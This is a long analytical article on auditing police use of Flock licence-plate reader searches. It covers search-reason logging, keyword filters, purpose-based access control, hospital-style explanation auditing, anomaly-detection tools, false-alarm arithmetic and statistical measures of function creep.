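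The fields are most useful in combination. Police in Deer Park, Texas, suspended an officer who had allegedly searched for one plate 165 times over several months, according to *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues over license plate cameras. Each search might have looked ordinary alone, and a reviewer would need both the user and the target to connect them.

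The user field identifies an account, which doesn't always show who was using it. KLCC's *Sen. Ron Wyden says he’s concerned Automatic License Plate readers are still* (2025) describes a letter in which the Oregon senator cited cases of federal agents using local officers' passwords. Flock began requiring multi-factor authentication in August 2026, which should make it harder to use someone else's account.

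A case reference is useful because it leads to a record made for another purpose. In the Texas abortion search, the case number linked the search to a file that contradicted the sheriff's account.

The follow-up should include exports. Police in Norfolk, Virginia, keep plate records for 21 days, but officers can download them and keep them longer. Flock was "not sure" whether it recorded these downloads, according to the Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). If it doesn't, someone could use a downloaded file for a new purpose without leaving a trace in the log.

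### 230,000 searches in Norfolk

The memorandum comes from a lawsuit by two drivers who argued that Norfolk's cameras violated the Fourth Amendment. The city had to hand over its search logs, which show in unusual detail what happens when officers can type any reason and nobody reads it.

Police had searched Norfolk's data more than 230,000 times since May 2023. The three most common reasons were "cj", "stolen" and "inv". The filing doesn't give separate totals for them, but together they accounted for nearly 75,000 searches, or almost a third. "Stolen" is brief, but it at least refers to one of the purposes for which towns buy the cameras. "Inv" presumably means investigation and "cj" criminal justice, and either could cover almost anything the police do.

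Nobody noticed that one officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason for a use, or asked why another repeatedly entered "protestor identification". The second entry matters more for detecting function creep because the officer openly stated what looks like a new purpose. The department first downloaded its audit files in February 2025, to produce them for the lawsuit, and nobody there looked at them until May. It knew of two possible cases of misuse, one of them an officer using the system to look for his missing cat, and had found neither through an audit.

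In June 2025, after a change in state law, the department began requiring a case or call number, the offence and a few words explaining the officer's suspicion. Staff now check that officers have filled in these fields, but not that the numbers are real. A city witness said checking the numbers "would be entirely too time consuming", which is probably true if someone has to do it by hand for thousands of searches a week.

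The new order also doesn't specify how a plate must be connected to the offence. Two officials gave different answers when asked whether an officer could look up every car that had passed a camera near a robbery. Even if an officer gave a truthful reason for such a search, a reviewer wouldn't know whether it was allowed.

The Institute for Justice represents the drivers and chose facts that helped them, but these facts come from the city's own records and testimony. The court ruled for the city, and the drivers planned to appeal (WHRO, 2026). The dispute was about whether the cameras were constitutional, so the ruling isn't evidence that the log was adequate.

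### Flock's successive designs

Flock has redesigned its reason field repeatedly since June 2025, so researchers can compare several designs in the same system. The comparison is rough because states passed new laws, towns changed their sharing settings and journalists began reading the logs over the same period. A fall in suspicious entries after a redesign therefore wouldn't prove that the redesign had worked. It is easier to establish what each design could not detect.

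**Free text.** Officers originally typed whatever reason they liked. The entries were often useless, but they also produced the most revealing evidence. Flock Safety (2025) audited the reasons given by agencies with access to Illinois data and removed 47 agencies that had affirmed they would follow Illinois law but then ran multiple searches for reasons it forbids. EFF found slurs or stereotypes about Romani people, which no official list of reasons would have included, in searches by more than 80 agencies, often with no mention of a crime.

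Officers can fill in a free-text field without giving a meaningful reason. The sheriff's office in Waukesha, Wisconsin, entered "f" as the reason for 806 searches, according to the Wisconsin Examiner. The office replied that its policy requires deputies to document their use of Flock in reports, so the real reasons may be recorded there. But other agencies can't see those reports, and EFF's Dave Maass asked how they were supposed to know whether such a search was legitimate.

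On 12 June 2025, Flock began using a keyword filter to check search reasons for terms that suggested a purpose banned in Illinois. If the filter found one, the search would leave out Illinois cameras. Flock applied the filter in California in July, according to Flock Safety (2026), and had made it available to all police customers by November. The filter covers immigration enforcement and reproductive care.

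The filter stops officers who plainly state a banned purpose, as many had been doing, but not those who give a vague reason. The ACLU of Maine reports that in Oregon search records for September 2025, the reason was listed as "investigation" 111 times and "hehehe" 20 times. By then, Flock had agreed with Wyden to remove Oregon from searches that mentioned abortion or immigration. There is no evidence that these searches had a banned purpose, but the filter couldn't have stopped them if they did. Wyden concluded in October that the safeguards weren't enough.

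The filter may also make function creep harder to detect. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) says that the platform doesn't "process, store, or log any prohibited queries". It is unclear whether the searching agency's own log records the attempt. For a town that has banned immigration searches, a record of refused attempts would be some of the best evidence of pressure to use its cameras for that purpose. Without it, the town might see immigration searches fall to zero and be unable to tell whether officers had stopped making them or had started entering "investigation" as the reason instead.

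In December 2025, Flock began requiring officers to choose at least one offence type from a menu before each search. The menu is based on the FBI's crime-reporting categories, with some additions. According to *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025), officers can select several types, and agency administrators can usually remove types from the list. The free-text field became optional unless the agency requires it or the officer selects "Other".

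Fixed categories are much easier to count than typed reasons, which helps measure a system's purpose mix, the share of its uses that falls under each purpose. But people can choose an inaccurate category as easily as they can type a vague word. *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO"*, TechSpot's summary of an EFF analysis, reports that joke entries continued into 2026 and that many officers select "Other". The ACLU (2026) objects that the menu gives police a list of acceptable purposes to pick from, whether or not the choice is accurate.

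The menu can also hide what free text would reveal. The sergeant in the Texas abortion case could have selected a missing-person category, if the menu had one, and left the text field blank. The public might then never have learned of the search.

Flock has let agencies require a case number since July 2025. In August 2026, Langley announced that all police searches would need one by the end of the year. Officers can bypass the requirement in an emergency, but the system will flag those searches for an administrator to review.

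Requiring a case number is the most promising of the changes because it connects the search with something outside the log. Its value depends on whether anyone checks the number. RANGE Media found 15 searches of the network in Spokane County, Washington, with variations of "bad guy" as the reason. An officer in Mississippi had run 11 of them and entered "NA" in the case-number field. Making the field compulsory wouldn't prevent this if it accepted any text. Langley called the results from agencies that already required a number "promising", but gave no figures and didn't say whether the software would compare numbers with an agency's records.

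### Checking the purpose before giving access

Langley also announced offence filtering, which will let a town, for example, accept outside searches for stolen cars but block those for immigration enforcement. The stated reason then determines what data an officer can see. Database researchers have worked on this idea since at least 2002, when Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM published *Hippocratic Databases*, named after the doctors' oath, which includes a promise of confidentiality. In their design, the database stores rules about what each kind of data may be used for, who may receive it and how long to keep it. Every query must include a purpose, and the database checks that purpose and the user against the rules before it returns anything.

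Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li developed this into a precise method called purpose-based access control, which they set out in a 2008 paper. An organisation first arranges its purposes in a tree, with general purposes above more specific ones. A small tree for a town's plate readers might look like this:

- Any use
  - Policing
    - Missing person
    - Investigation
      - Stolen vehicle
      - Robbery
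      - Protest activity
  - Immigration enforcement
  - Traffic planning

The organisation then labels its data with a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. Allowing a purpose also allows every purpose below it in the tree, and A↓ denotes this larger set. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits every purpose above or below it, and P↕ denotes the full set of prohibited purposes. The data is available for a stated purpose s only if s is in A↓ and not in P↕.

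Suppose the town allows "Policing" and prohibits "Protest activity". Five requests would turn out as follows:

| Stated purpose | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Allow | It is below "Policing" and neither above nor below "Protest activity" |
| Missing person | Allow | The same reason |
| Protest activity | Refuse | The town has prohibited it |
| Investigation | Refuse | It is above "Protest activity" |
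| Immigration enforcement | Refuse | It is not below "Policing" |

In the fourth decision, "investigation" is too general because it could include the prohibited purpose, so the officer has to give a more specific reason. Flock's keyword filter instead blocked specific reasons and accepted "investigation".

Byun and Li also check whether the user may claim the stated purpose. The town could let detectives state "Robbery" and traffic engineers state only "Traffic planning". An engineer's request would then fail even if the engineer falsely stated "Robbery".

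Labels can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single value, so each town in a shared network could label its own records. A nationwide search for immigration enforcement would return records only from towns that allow that use, and one town's choice wouldn't limit another's.

This method controls the query but not what happens to the results. An analyst could run a permitted search and copy the results into a spreadsheet for traffic planning. Policy Zones, which Meta's engineers described publicly in 2024, are meant to prevent that kind of reuse inside the company's own systems. Engineers attach a label to data that states how the company may use it, and any program that reads the data comes under the same restriction. When the program tries to send data somewhere, the infrastructure blocks the transfer unless the destination has a compatible label. Engineers can start in a mode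 that only records violations, which lets them fix legitimate programs before blocking begins.

For plate readers, such a system could stop a program from copying records into a planning dashboard if they are labelled for investigations. It would still depend on engineers labelling the data correctly. Engineers can also declare that a transfer no longer carries restricted data, so a reviewer should check those declarations as well as blocked transfers. The system couldn't stop an officer from reading a location off the screen and phoning a federal agent.

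### False purposes

Neither method can verify that a stated purpose is true. A detective who is allowed to search records for robbery investigations can enter "Robbery" while looking for a former partner, and the database will release the records because it checks only whether the detective is allowed to give that reason.

A better design would rely less on what the officer enters. The officer could enter only a case number, and the software would look it up in the agency's records, confirm that the case is open and take the offence from the file. It could also check whether the officer is assigned to the case. Norfolk's witnesses said that verifying numbers would take too long, but a computer could make these checks in a moment. An officer could still attach a search to an unrelated case, so somebody would need to compare a sample of searches with the case files.

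These weaknesses are probably more serious for individual misuse than for function creep. A stalker expects the department to object and so has a reason to lie. Officers whose superiors accept a new use may have no reason to hide it, and in early 2025 many of them openly typed "immigration". To make immigration enforcement routine under purpose-based access control, the department would have to change the allowed purposes, and a reviewer could see when it did so. Recorded reasons become less useful for detecting function creep once officers know that outsiders object to the new use, because they then have a reason to be vague.

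### Who may read the log

Flock had a reason to restrict full logs, since they contain sensitive information. By late 2025, several police departments had released logs without removing the license plates. The website HaveIBeenFlocked collected the logs into a searchable database covering more than 2.3 million plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*.

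In an email to Flock's police customers dated 9 December, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, Colwell (2025) announced changes to the Network Audit, which lists searches by outside agencies. The audit would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the free-text reason, but it would keep the searching agency's name, the date, the offence type and a unique search identifier. Colwell wrote that the removals were "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety".

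The email gave 31 January 2026 as the planned date, but one police department told a records requester that names, plates and vehicle descriptions had disappeared on 11 December. It is less clear what happened to the typed reason. The day after the email, Thomas wrote that Network Audits included reasons and case numbers, and the redacted entries van Pelt published in December still showed both.

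The safety argument has some merit. A suspect could learn from a public log that police were looking for their car. Innocent people could also suffer if neighbours learned that police had searched for them. Van Pelt, who runs HaveIBeenFlocked and strongly opposes the redactions, found that someone had pasted a record of a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into a case-number field.

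But this is mainly an argument for redacting the copies that agencies release to the public. Flock withheld the information from the agencies too, as 404 Media pointed out. In June 2025, Langley had promised that each search and its reason were "preserved permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose camera was included".

Outside auditors can no longer connect searches with each other. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Agency Redactions* explains that without plates, they can't distinguish one "investigation" from another. If an officer in another state searches for the same car 400 times, a town now sees 400 entries from that officer's agency and can't tell that they concern one car. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a South Carolina town where civilians audit local officers' searches but can't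 audit those by outside agencies. The town could use the identifier to ask the other agency about a search, but it would need some reason to pick that search out of thousands.

Outsiders can still find misuse when an agency releases enough detail about its officers. In September 2026, a Florida sergeant faced criminal charges after a reporter noticed unusual patterns in public search logs, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

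Without the names, a reviewer checking for function creep can still count searches by agency and offence type. Losing the typed reasons would be a bigger problem, because a category such as "Other" doesn't show that a search concerned a protest or an abortion.

Making logs public has a drawback, because officers may write less if they expect strangers to read their entries. 404 Media reported in *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area advised agencies to keep their reasons "as vague as permissible". The centre suggested "Investigation" as an example, according to HaveIBeenFlocked. Following this advice would make the log less useful to everyone, including the department's own supervisors.

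One compromise is to give different readers different versions of the log. The searching agency, the agencies whose cameras it searched and an independent auditor could see the full log, under a duty of confidentiality. The public version could replace each name and plate with a consistent code, so that 400 searches for one car would still stand out. The codes would have to be generated with a secret key, or anyone could run every possible plate through the same formula and match the results.

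Even then, people may be able to work out who is behind a code. Some agencies' public pages once used a consistent code for each officer, and HaveIBeenFlocked matched codes with names. Agencies then replaced the codes with the word "redacted". Changing the codes every month would make such matching harder, but the public could then follow a pattern only within one month.

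## Auditing individual uses

An auditor has to compare a stated reason with facts that the user didn't enter to find out whether it is true. The Washington Post's August 2026 investigation, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, describes an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, who allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, and allegedly labelled searches for her car as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty. Police do carry out welfare checks, so a supervisor who read only the log would have had little reason to object.

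### Random samples and case files

In the simplest audit, an auditor picks searches at random and asks the officers who ran them to justify them. The auditor reads the case file and checks how the vehicle is connected to the case. This needs no special software, and officers can't predict which searches will be picked.

The more common a problem is, the smaller the random sample needed to find it. If one search in 1,000 is improper, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one, and an auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But if a department has started using its cameras for a new purpose that accounts for 5% of searches, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Small random samples are therefore much better at finding function creep than at finding a single officer who uses the system to stalk someone. To find individual misuse, it makes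 more sense to sample a few searches from every officer and then look at everything else the officer did with those plates.

Software can match the whole log to case records, but only if officers enter case numbers. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, told the Post that less than 3% of local searches had been linked to a criminal case. The Institute for Justice lists at least 56 apparent misuses in Alexandria, Virginia, most involving a missing case number or an inadequate explanation. These entries broke department policy, but it isn't possible to tell from them why the officers searched.

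Even with a valid case number, the link between the plate and the case might be a witness's description that appears only in a written statement, and someone would have to read the statement to find it.

### Explaining an access from other records

Hospitals have studied this problem for longer, because far more employees can open a patient's record than have a reason to. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried to infer the reason for each access from data the hospital already held, without asking staff to enter one.

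Their method uses explanation templates. A template is a database query that starts from the patient in a log entry, passes through other tables and ends at the employee who opened the record. The simplest template checks whether the patient had an appointment with the doctor who opened the record. A longer one checks whether the patient had an appointment with another doctor in the same department. An appointment with someone else doesn't explain the access unless the data links that person to the employee who opened the record.

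Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. A few handwritten templates explained 90% of the accesses, but most of these were repeat accesses, which the method explained by the employee's earlier access to the same record. Templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses, largely because those records list the doctor but not the nurses.

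To fill this gap, an algorithm grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the log.

Even if only 6% of the week's accesses were unexplained, the hospital would have about 270,000 to review. Many would be innocent. For example, nurses who help with intravenous lines work across the hospital, and the data didn't record why each of them saw a patient. Counting repeats as explained also means that an employee who snoops on a patient's record once can open it again without being flagged. Applied to licence-plate readers, this rule would excuse the repeated searches seen in many stalking cases.

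Fabbri and LeFevre also mixed in fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With the broadest of the inferred groups, more than 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real, so the templates didn't simply explain everything. But this test doesn't measure how much snooping they would catch, because snoopers look up colleagues and relatives rather than random patients, and those people may well be patients of someone the snooper works with.

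A police department could write similar templates for license plate searches. One might link a plate to a stolen-vehicle report, the report to a case, and the case to the officer who searched. If an officer looked up a former romantic partner's plate, the records would usually contain no such chain of links, provided the department didn't accept an earlier search as an explanation.

### Replaying a case against the permitted process

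Explanation templates apply to one access at a time. *Purpose Control*, by Petković, Prandi and Zannone, instead checks whether the whole sequence of accesses in a case makes sense for the stated purpose.

They give the example of a cardiologist recruiting patients for a clinical trial. If he gives the trial as his purpose, the hospital's system will show him only the records of patients who agreed to research, so he claims "treatment" instead and gets more records. Access control can't stop him because he is allowed to open records for treatment.

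The hospital first draws its treatment process as a flowchart. A general practitioner sees the patient and may refer them to a cardiologist, who can order tests before making a diagnosis. The diagnosis then goes back to the general practitioner, who prescribes treatment. An algorithm goes through the log entries for one case in order and tracks which steps the flowchart allows next. If an entry isn't one of those steps, the algorithm reports an infringement.

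One patient, Jane, has a real treatment case with 16 log entries, all of which fit. Her record also appears under a second treatment case, which has only one entry, made by the cardiologist. No general practitioner had seen or referred her in that case, so the replay fails at once.

Replay is harder to fool than a check on the stated reason, because faking a full treatment case would require other staff to take part. But the cardiologist could put Jane's real case number on an improper access, and Petković and colleagues accept that this would work while a legitimate access was under way. Replay also requires the log to record the task and the case for every access, which many systems don't do.

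The method suits work that follows a fairly fixed order. When a plate reader detects a stolen car, the steps might be a theft report, an alert, a dispatcher's confirmation and a stop. A murder investigation has no such order, and a flowchart loose enough to allow every legitimate investigation would probably allow many improper searches too. Emergencies would cause false alarms even in hospitals, because staff sometimes have good reason to skip a step.

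### When an action serves a purpose

Each of these methods relies on an informal idea of what it means to do something for a purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives a formal definition, under which an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

Suppose a physician takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that he owns. He says he sent it to reach a diagnosis, but he also stood to profit. If the X-ray already showed what was wrong, he would have reached the same diagnosis without sending it, so sending it was redundant and doesn't count as serving that purpose.

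Requiring that the step was necessary would be too strict. If either of two specialists could have made the diagnosis, it wasn't necessary to send the X-ray to the first or to the second, but the physician had to choose one. The plan can also fail, as when a physician orders a test for a diagnosis and the result is inconclusive.

To make this precise, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. A strategy σ specifies which action to take in each state q. Its value is:

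V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)

Here r scores how well the action serves the purpose in the current state, t gives the probability of moving to each possible next state q′, and the sum runs over those states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later results less weight. The auditor finds the strategies with the highest value and removes those with redundant actions. If none of the remaining strategies includes the logged action, that action wasn't for that purpose.

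An action can fit a plan for a purpose without being done for that purpose. If the physician's own practice offered the best available test, sending the X-ray there would fit a plan for treatment even if he was thinking only of the money. So an auditor can sometimes rule out a purpose but can never be sure it was the real one. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm with a similar limit. It automatically checks logs against conditions such as timing, but someone has to check purposes and beliefs by other means.

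The account also assumes that people plan well and that the auditor's model is right. A physician who chose the second-best test in good faith would look like a violator. Building such a model for every police investigation seems unrealistic, but an auditor can still ask what the search contributed to the stated purpose.

According to the current sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, a former sheriff searched for his own wife's car several times a day for weeks. The former sheriff said he was checking the system's reliability, and the state attorney general decided not to charge him. Searching once for a car whose location he already knew could be a sensible test, but dozens of searches would fit that purpose only if each added something to the test. An auditor could ask whether he had ever compared the results with the car's actual location.

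### Flock's Audit Assistance

Anomaly detection identifies unusual behaviour but not the reason for it. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 system by Menon and colleagues that learned which hospital staff usually open which patients' records and flagged departures from that pattern. The system used past data from a single site and ignored the time of day.

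Flock released a similar tool, Audit Assistance, in April 2026. It scans for activity such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers, and notifies supervisors. Security Systems News' *Flock Safety introduces Audit Assistance tool for accountable public safety technology* says the tool picks out patterns that "fall outside an agency's typical usage". A new purpose adopted by the whole department could therefore look normal.

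The tool was voluntary at first. A Flock spokesman told the Post that about one in four agencies had switched it on. In mid-August, Langley said that more than a third had done so and that every police customer would have to use it by the end of the year. Flock also planned to automatically suspend access for users whose activity met "defined criteria for abnormal behavior" until an administrator had reviewed it. The announcement didn't include the criteria.

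Several departments have credited the tool with finding misuse. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, including four officers, whom it accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. Flock said that police in Albany, Georgia, had fired five officers after similar warnings. Morales reported for CNN that the tool flagged an officer in Shively, Kentucky, who was accused of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times.

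A simple detector can find cases like that. Before Flock released Audit Assistance, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, ran 2,707 searches on 101 days for 42 plates and gave four reasons. He searched for one plate 411 times, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*. Authorities arrested him for stalking in November 2025, and he died before trial. Audit Assistance would presumably have flagged this pattern, but it would have sent its warnings to administrators or commanders within the agency he led.

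Less frequent misuse is harder to detect. According to the Institute for Justice, the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, fired an investigator over as few as two searches. Another deputy there ran ten searches for a colleague who had no access to the system. Two searches wouldn't stand out among hundreds, and searches spread across several colleagues' accounts might not either.

### Counting officers' personal searches

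The Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes or charged with doing so. Forty-six of these cases involved Flock's system. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

By early December 2026, the Institute for Justice's database showed 279 incidents, but it also includes wrongful stops caused by camera errors and agencies that had access without authorisation, so the two counts can't be compared directly. More than 40 of the database's entries are from September 2026, probably because departments and reporters had started looking for incidents rather than because officers became so much worse in one month.

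David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in Flock, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". The 46 cases equal about 0.03% of Flock's 140,000 active users, but they include only officers who were caught. In Niceville, Florida, an officer who lost his job over 192 improper searches told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in the department misused the system. The police chief said an audit had found only one offender. The officer had a motive to exaggerate, and the chief's claim depends on how good the audit was.

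Audits across a whole department are a better source, although they can be hard to interpret. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that Atlanta's police reviewed 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further investigation. A low rate could mean that officers behaved well or that the audit missed a lot of misuse. The rate is also a share of searches, not of officers, so one officer could account for many of the 79.

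The Institute for Justice lists three officers in Little Rock, Arkansas, who were suspended with pay in October 2026 for unspecified misuse. Carscoops reported that 191 of the city's officers had used the system between March 2022 and December 2025. Three out of 191 is about 1.6%, roughly 50 times the national figure of 0.03%. Suspension isn't proof of misuse, and a city that makes the news may be worse than average, but the gap suggests that the national figure could be far too low.

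### How many flags would be right

As with proctoring software, false alarms can outnumber true ones when misuse is rare. Suppose that 0.5% of Flock's 140,000 users misuse the system in a year, and that a tool flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. The tool would flag 560 people who misused the system and 1,393 who didn't. These rates are assumed because Flock's real ones aren't known.

There would be 700 users misusing the system, and the tool would flag 560 of them. It would also flag 1,393 of the other 139,300. Of 1,953 flagged users, only 29% would have done anything wrong. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

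| Users misusing the system | Other users flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 560 | 1,393 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 112 | 1,399 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 560 | 139 | 80% |

A tool could still be well worth having if only 29% of its flags were correct. Flock has contracts with an estimated 7,000 police agencies, so 1,953 flags a year would be fewer than one for every three agencies. A supervisor could check each flag by asking the officer and reading the case file. Supervisors would have much more to check if the tool flagged 1% of innocent users every month.

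False alarms matter more when a flag has automatic consequences. In the first scenario, automatic suspension of access would lock out 1,393 officers who had done nothing wrong, some of whom might be looking for a missing child. A detective who searches for a kidnapper's car 50 times in one night would look very unusual. It would be safer to set a lower threshold for notifying a supervisor than for suspending access.

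### Estimating what an audit misses

Rankin and Lauer reported that the ACLU called most of Flock's August changes "retreads" of inadequate safety measures. The firings in Savannah and Albany don't show whether that criticism is fair, because they provide no evidence about the misuse that Audit Assistance missed. According to the Institute for Justice, a Milwaukee officer's alleged tracking of his romantic partner came to light only after the people he tracked looked up their own plates on HaveIBeenFlocked. There are at least three ways to estimate how common such cases are.

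Planting test searches is one way to estimate how much misuse a tool detects. A supervisor could ask a few officers to search for department-owned cars in patterns copied from known cases of misuse, without telling the people who review the flags. If the tool flagged 40 of 50 tests, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. The tests should include infrequent searches and plausible false reasons, because a tool that flags 400 searches for one plate may not flag four. The estimate covers only the kinds of misuse the tests imitate.

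Another method is to review a random sample of users whom the tool didn't flag. If auditors examine 300 of them thoroughly and find no misuse, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean results would be just under 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean reviews gives the approximate limit for other sample sizes.

A limit of 1% can still mean many people in a large group. In the first scenario above, the tool left about 138,000 users unflagged. One per cent of them would be 1,380, more than twice the 560 offenders that the tool caught. Auditors would need about 3,000 clean reviews to bring the limit down to 0.1%. They would also have to read case files, not just the logs, to recognise misuse.

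The third method compares two independent detectors. Suppose Audit Assistance leads to 50 confirmed cases in a state and a separate check against case records leads to 40, with 20 found by both. Audit Assistance found half of the cases that the records check found. If it also found half of all cases, the total would be about 100. Together, the two detectors found 70 different cases, so about 30 would remain undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

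The estimate depends heavily on the two methods being independent. If both are good at finding officers who search hundreds of times and bad at finding those who search twice, their results will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. Complaints from people who suspect that someone is tracking them would be a useful second source, because they don't depend on how a search looks in the log. But they aren't fully independent, since people are more likely to notice frequent tracking.

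Most police departments would have too few confirmed cases for this calculation. A state auditor could pool results from many agencies, and so could Flock once all of them use Audit Assistance.

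## Measuring change across the whole system

Tools like Flock's Audit Assistance, which compare searches with an agency's typical usage, can miss a use that the whole agency has adopted. Detecting that kind of change requires measuring usage across the agency as a whole.

An EFF analysis of millions of Flock searches, published in May 2026, found that school police at Buford City Schools in Georgia, a district with about 6,000 pupils, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. Officers gave the reason as school residency verification, or simply "RV". These checks made up more than half of the department's searches over the whole period and three-quarters in the last three months. Comparing officers with their colleagues might therefore have flagged one who searched only for stolen cars as more unusual than one who only checked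 where families lived.

The district defended the searches, saying that its schools are highly sought after and that residency fraud is a continuing problem. The searches were therefore a practice the district accepted rather than misuse by an individual. Whether they were function creep within Buford depends on what the district had told families when it began using Flock. Function creep is clearer for the other towns involved, because some of the searches covered more than 5,800 networks and few of those towns can have bought cameras to help a Georgia school district enforce its residency rules.

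### Background checks and loud music

EFF also found searches that had little to do with the serious crimes police usually cite when they ask for cameras. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across 6,306 networks and listed the reason as "EMPLOYMENT". Officers at 26 agencies ran searches over noise complaints, including house parties and loud exhausts, and some of these searches covered more than 6,500 networks.

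In Delhi Township, Ohio, police ran 35 searches related to pupils at five schools during three months of 2025. They told EFF that they were investigating forms they believed to be false, rather than checking every family, and parents had received a warning that a false statement could be a felony. That is a better reason than routine checking, but the department didn't say what evidence an officer needed before searching or how often the suspicion turned out to be right.

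Apart from Buford's, these numbers are very small for an analysis of millions of searches, and they don't by themselves support EFF's description of "massive, unchecked mission creep". Even Buford's searches would barely be noticeable in a national total and stand out only in separate figures for each agency, which is a good reason to calculate them.

### Indicators for each route

The table gives an indicator for each route to function creep. It also includes reach, because a search of thousands of networks affects many more people than a search of one.

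| Indicator | What to calculate | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose mix | Share of searches under each purpose | Officers may change the label and carry on as before |
| Users | Active accounts and outside agencies, split into local, out-of-state, federal and non-police | A shared network can grow without anyone taking more interest in the town |
| Reach | Median number of networks per search, for each purpose | The software may search every available network by default |
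| Data links | Hot lists, outside databases and sharing agreements in force | The number of links doesn't show how much data passes through them |
| Features | Functions switched on, with the date of first use | Some functions work without anyone running a search |
| Consequences | Stops, arrests, penalties and other outcomes per 100 uses, for each purpose | Another organisation may hold the record |

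The number of outside searches is a poor measure of outside interest. WSB-TV reports that Dunwoody, Georgia, belongs to a sharing network of more than 6,000 agencies, whose searches reach its cameras tens of thousands of times a day. Most of those searches presumably have nothing to do with Dunwoody. The city would learn more from the first search by a federal agency or a school district than from another thousand by police departments that already search its cameras.

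The number of networks a search covers is more informative when you also know the search's purpose. An officer looking for a kidnapper may need cameras in several states, but checking whether a child lives in Buford seems unlikely to require 5,800 networks.

Outsiders already calculate some of these figures. HaveIBeenFlocked publishes counts of searches for minor offences and for non-criminal purposes such as code enforcement and traffic planning, and shows how often agencies choose each reason from Flock's menu. It also charts searches per day, but notes that gaps in its collection of logs affect this chart, so a sudden fall could simply mean that an agency stopped releasing records. An agency using its own complete log wouldn't have this problem.

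### Comparing two periods

Banks have a standard way to measure whether a mix has changed. When a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, it records the share of customers in each risk group. Later it compares these shares with those of its current customers, using the population stability index (PSI). For a purpose mix, the formula is:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of searches under purpose j in the baseline, pⱼ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, so a rise in one purpose doesn't cancel out a fall in another.

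By convention, a value below 0.10 means no important change, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 indicates a material change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis and describes them as arbitrary.

Buford's figures can serve as an example. The share of residency checks was probably lower in 2025 alone than over the whole 15 months, but 50% is a usable round baseline.

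| Purpose | Baseline | Now | Difference | ln(now / baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | 50% | 75% | +0.25 | +0.41 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 50% | 25% | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.17 |

The total is 0.27, just above the upper threshold. If the district had declared that residency checks would make up no more than 5% of its searches, and that figure were the baseline, the index would be 2.83, more than ten times the threshold. The change looks borderline when measured against Buford's own recent past because most of it had already happened by then.

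A moving baseline can hide gradual change. If residency checks rose by five percentage points each quarter, from 5% to 25% of searches over a year, the index would never exceed 0.04 when calculated against the previous quarter, but it would reach 0.37 against the original 5%. The "imperceptible" change in Koops's definition could look like this, so a monitor should keep the original baseline even after adopting a newer one.

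The index becomes infinite if a category appears in one period and not in the other, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. A bank may rarely meet this problem, but someone looking for function creep hopes to find entirely new purposes. The simplest solution is to report new purposes separately as soon as they appear and use the index for the rest.

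They also propose a measure that is easier to explain to a town council. It takes the smaller of the current and baseline shares for each purpose, then adds these up. For Buford, the result is 75% against a baseline of 50% residency checks, but only 30% against a baseline of 5%. In the second case, this means 30% of the current mix matches what the district would have declared. The measure also stays finite when a new purpose appears.

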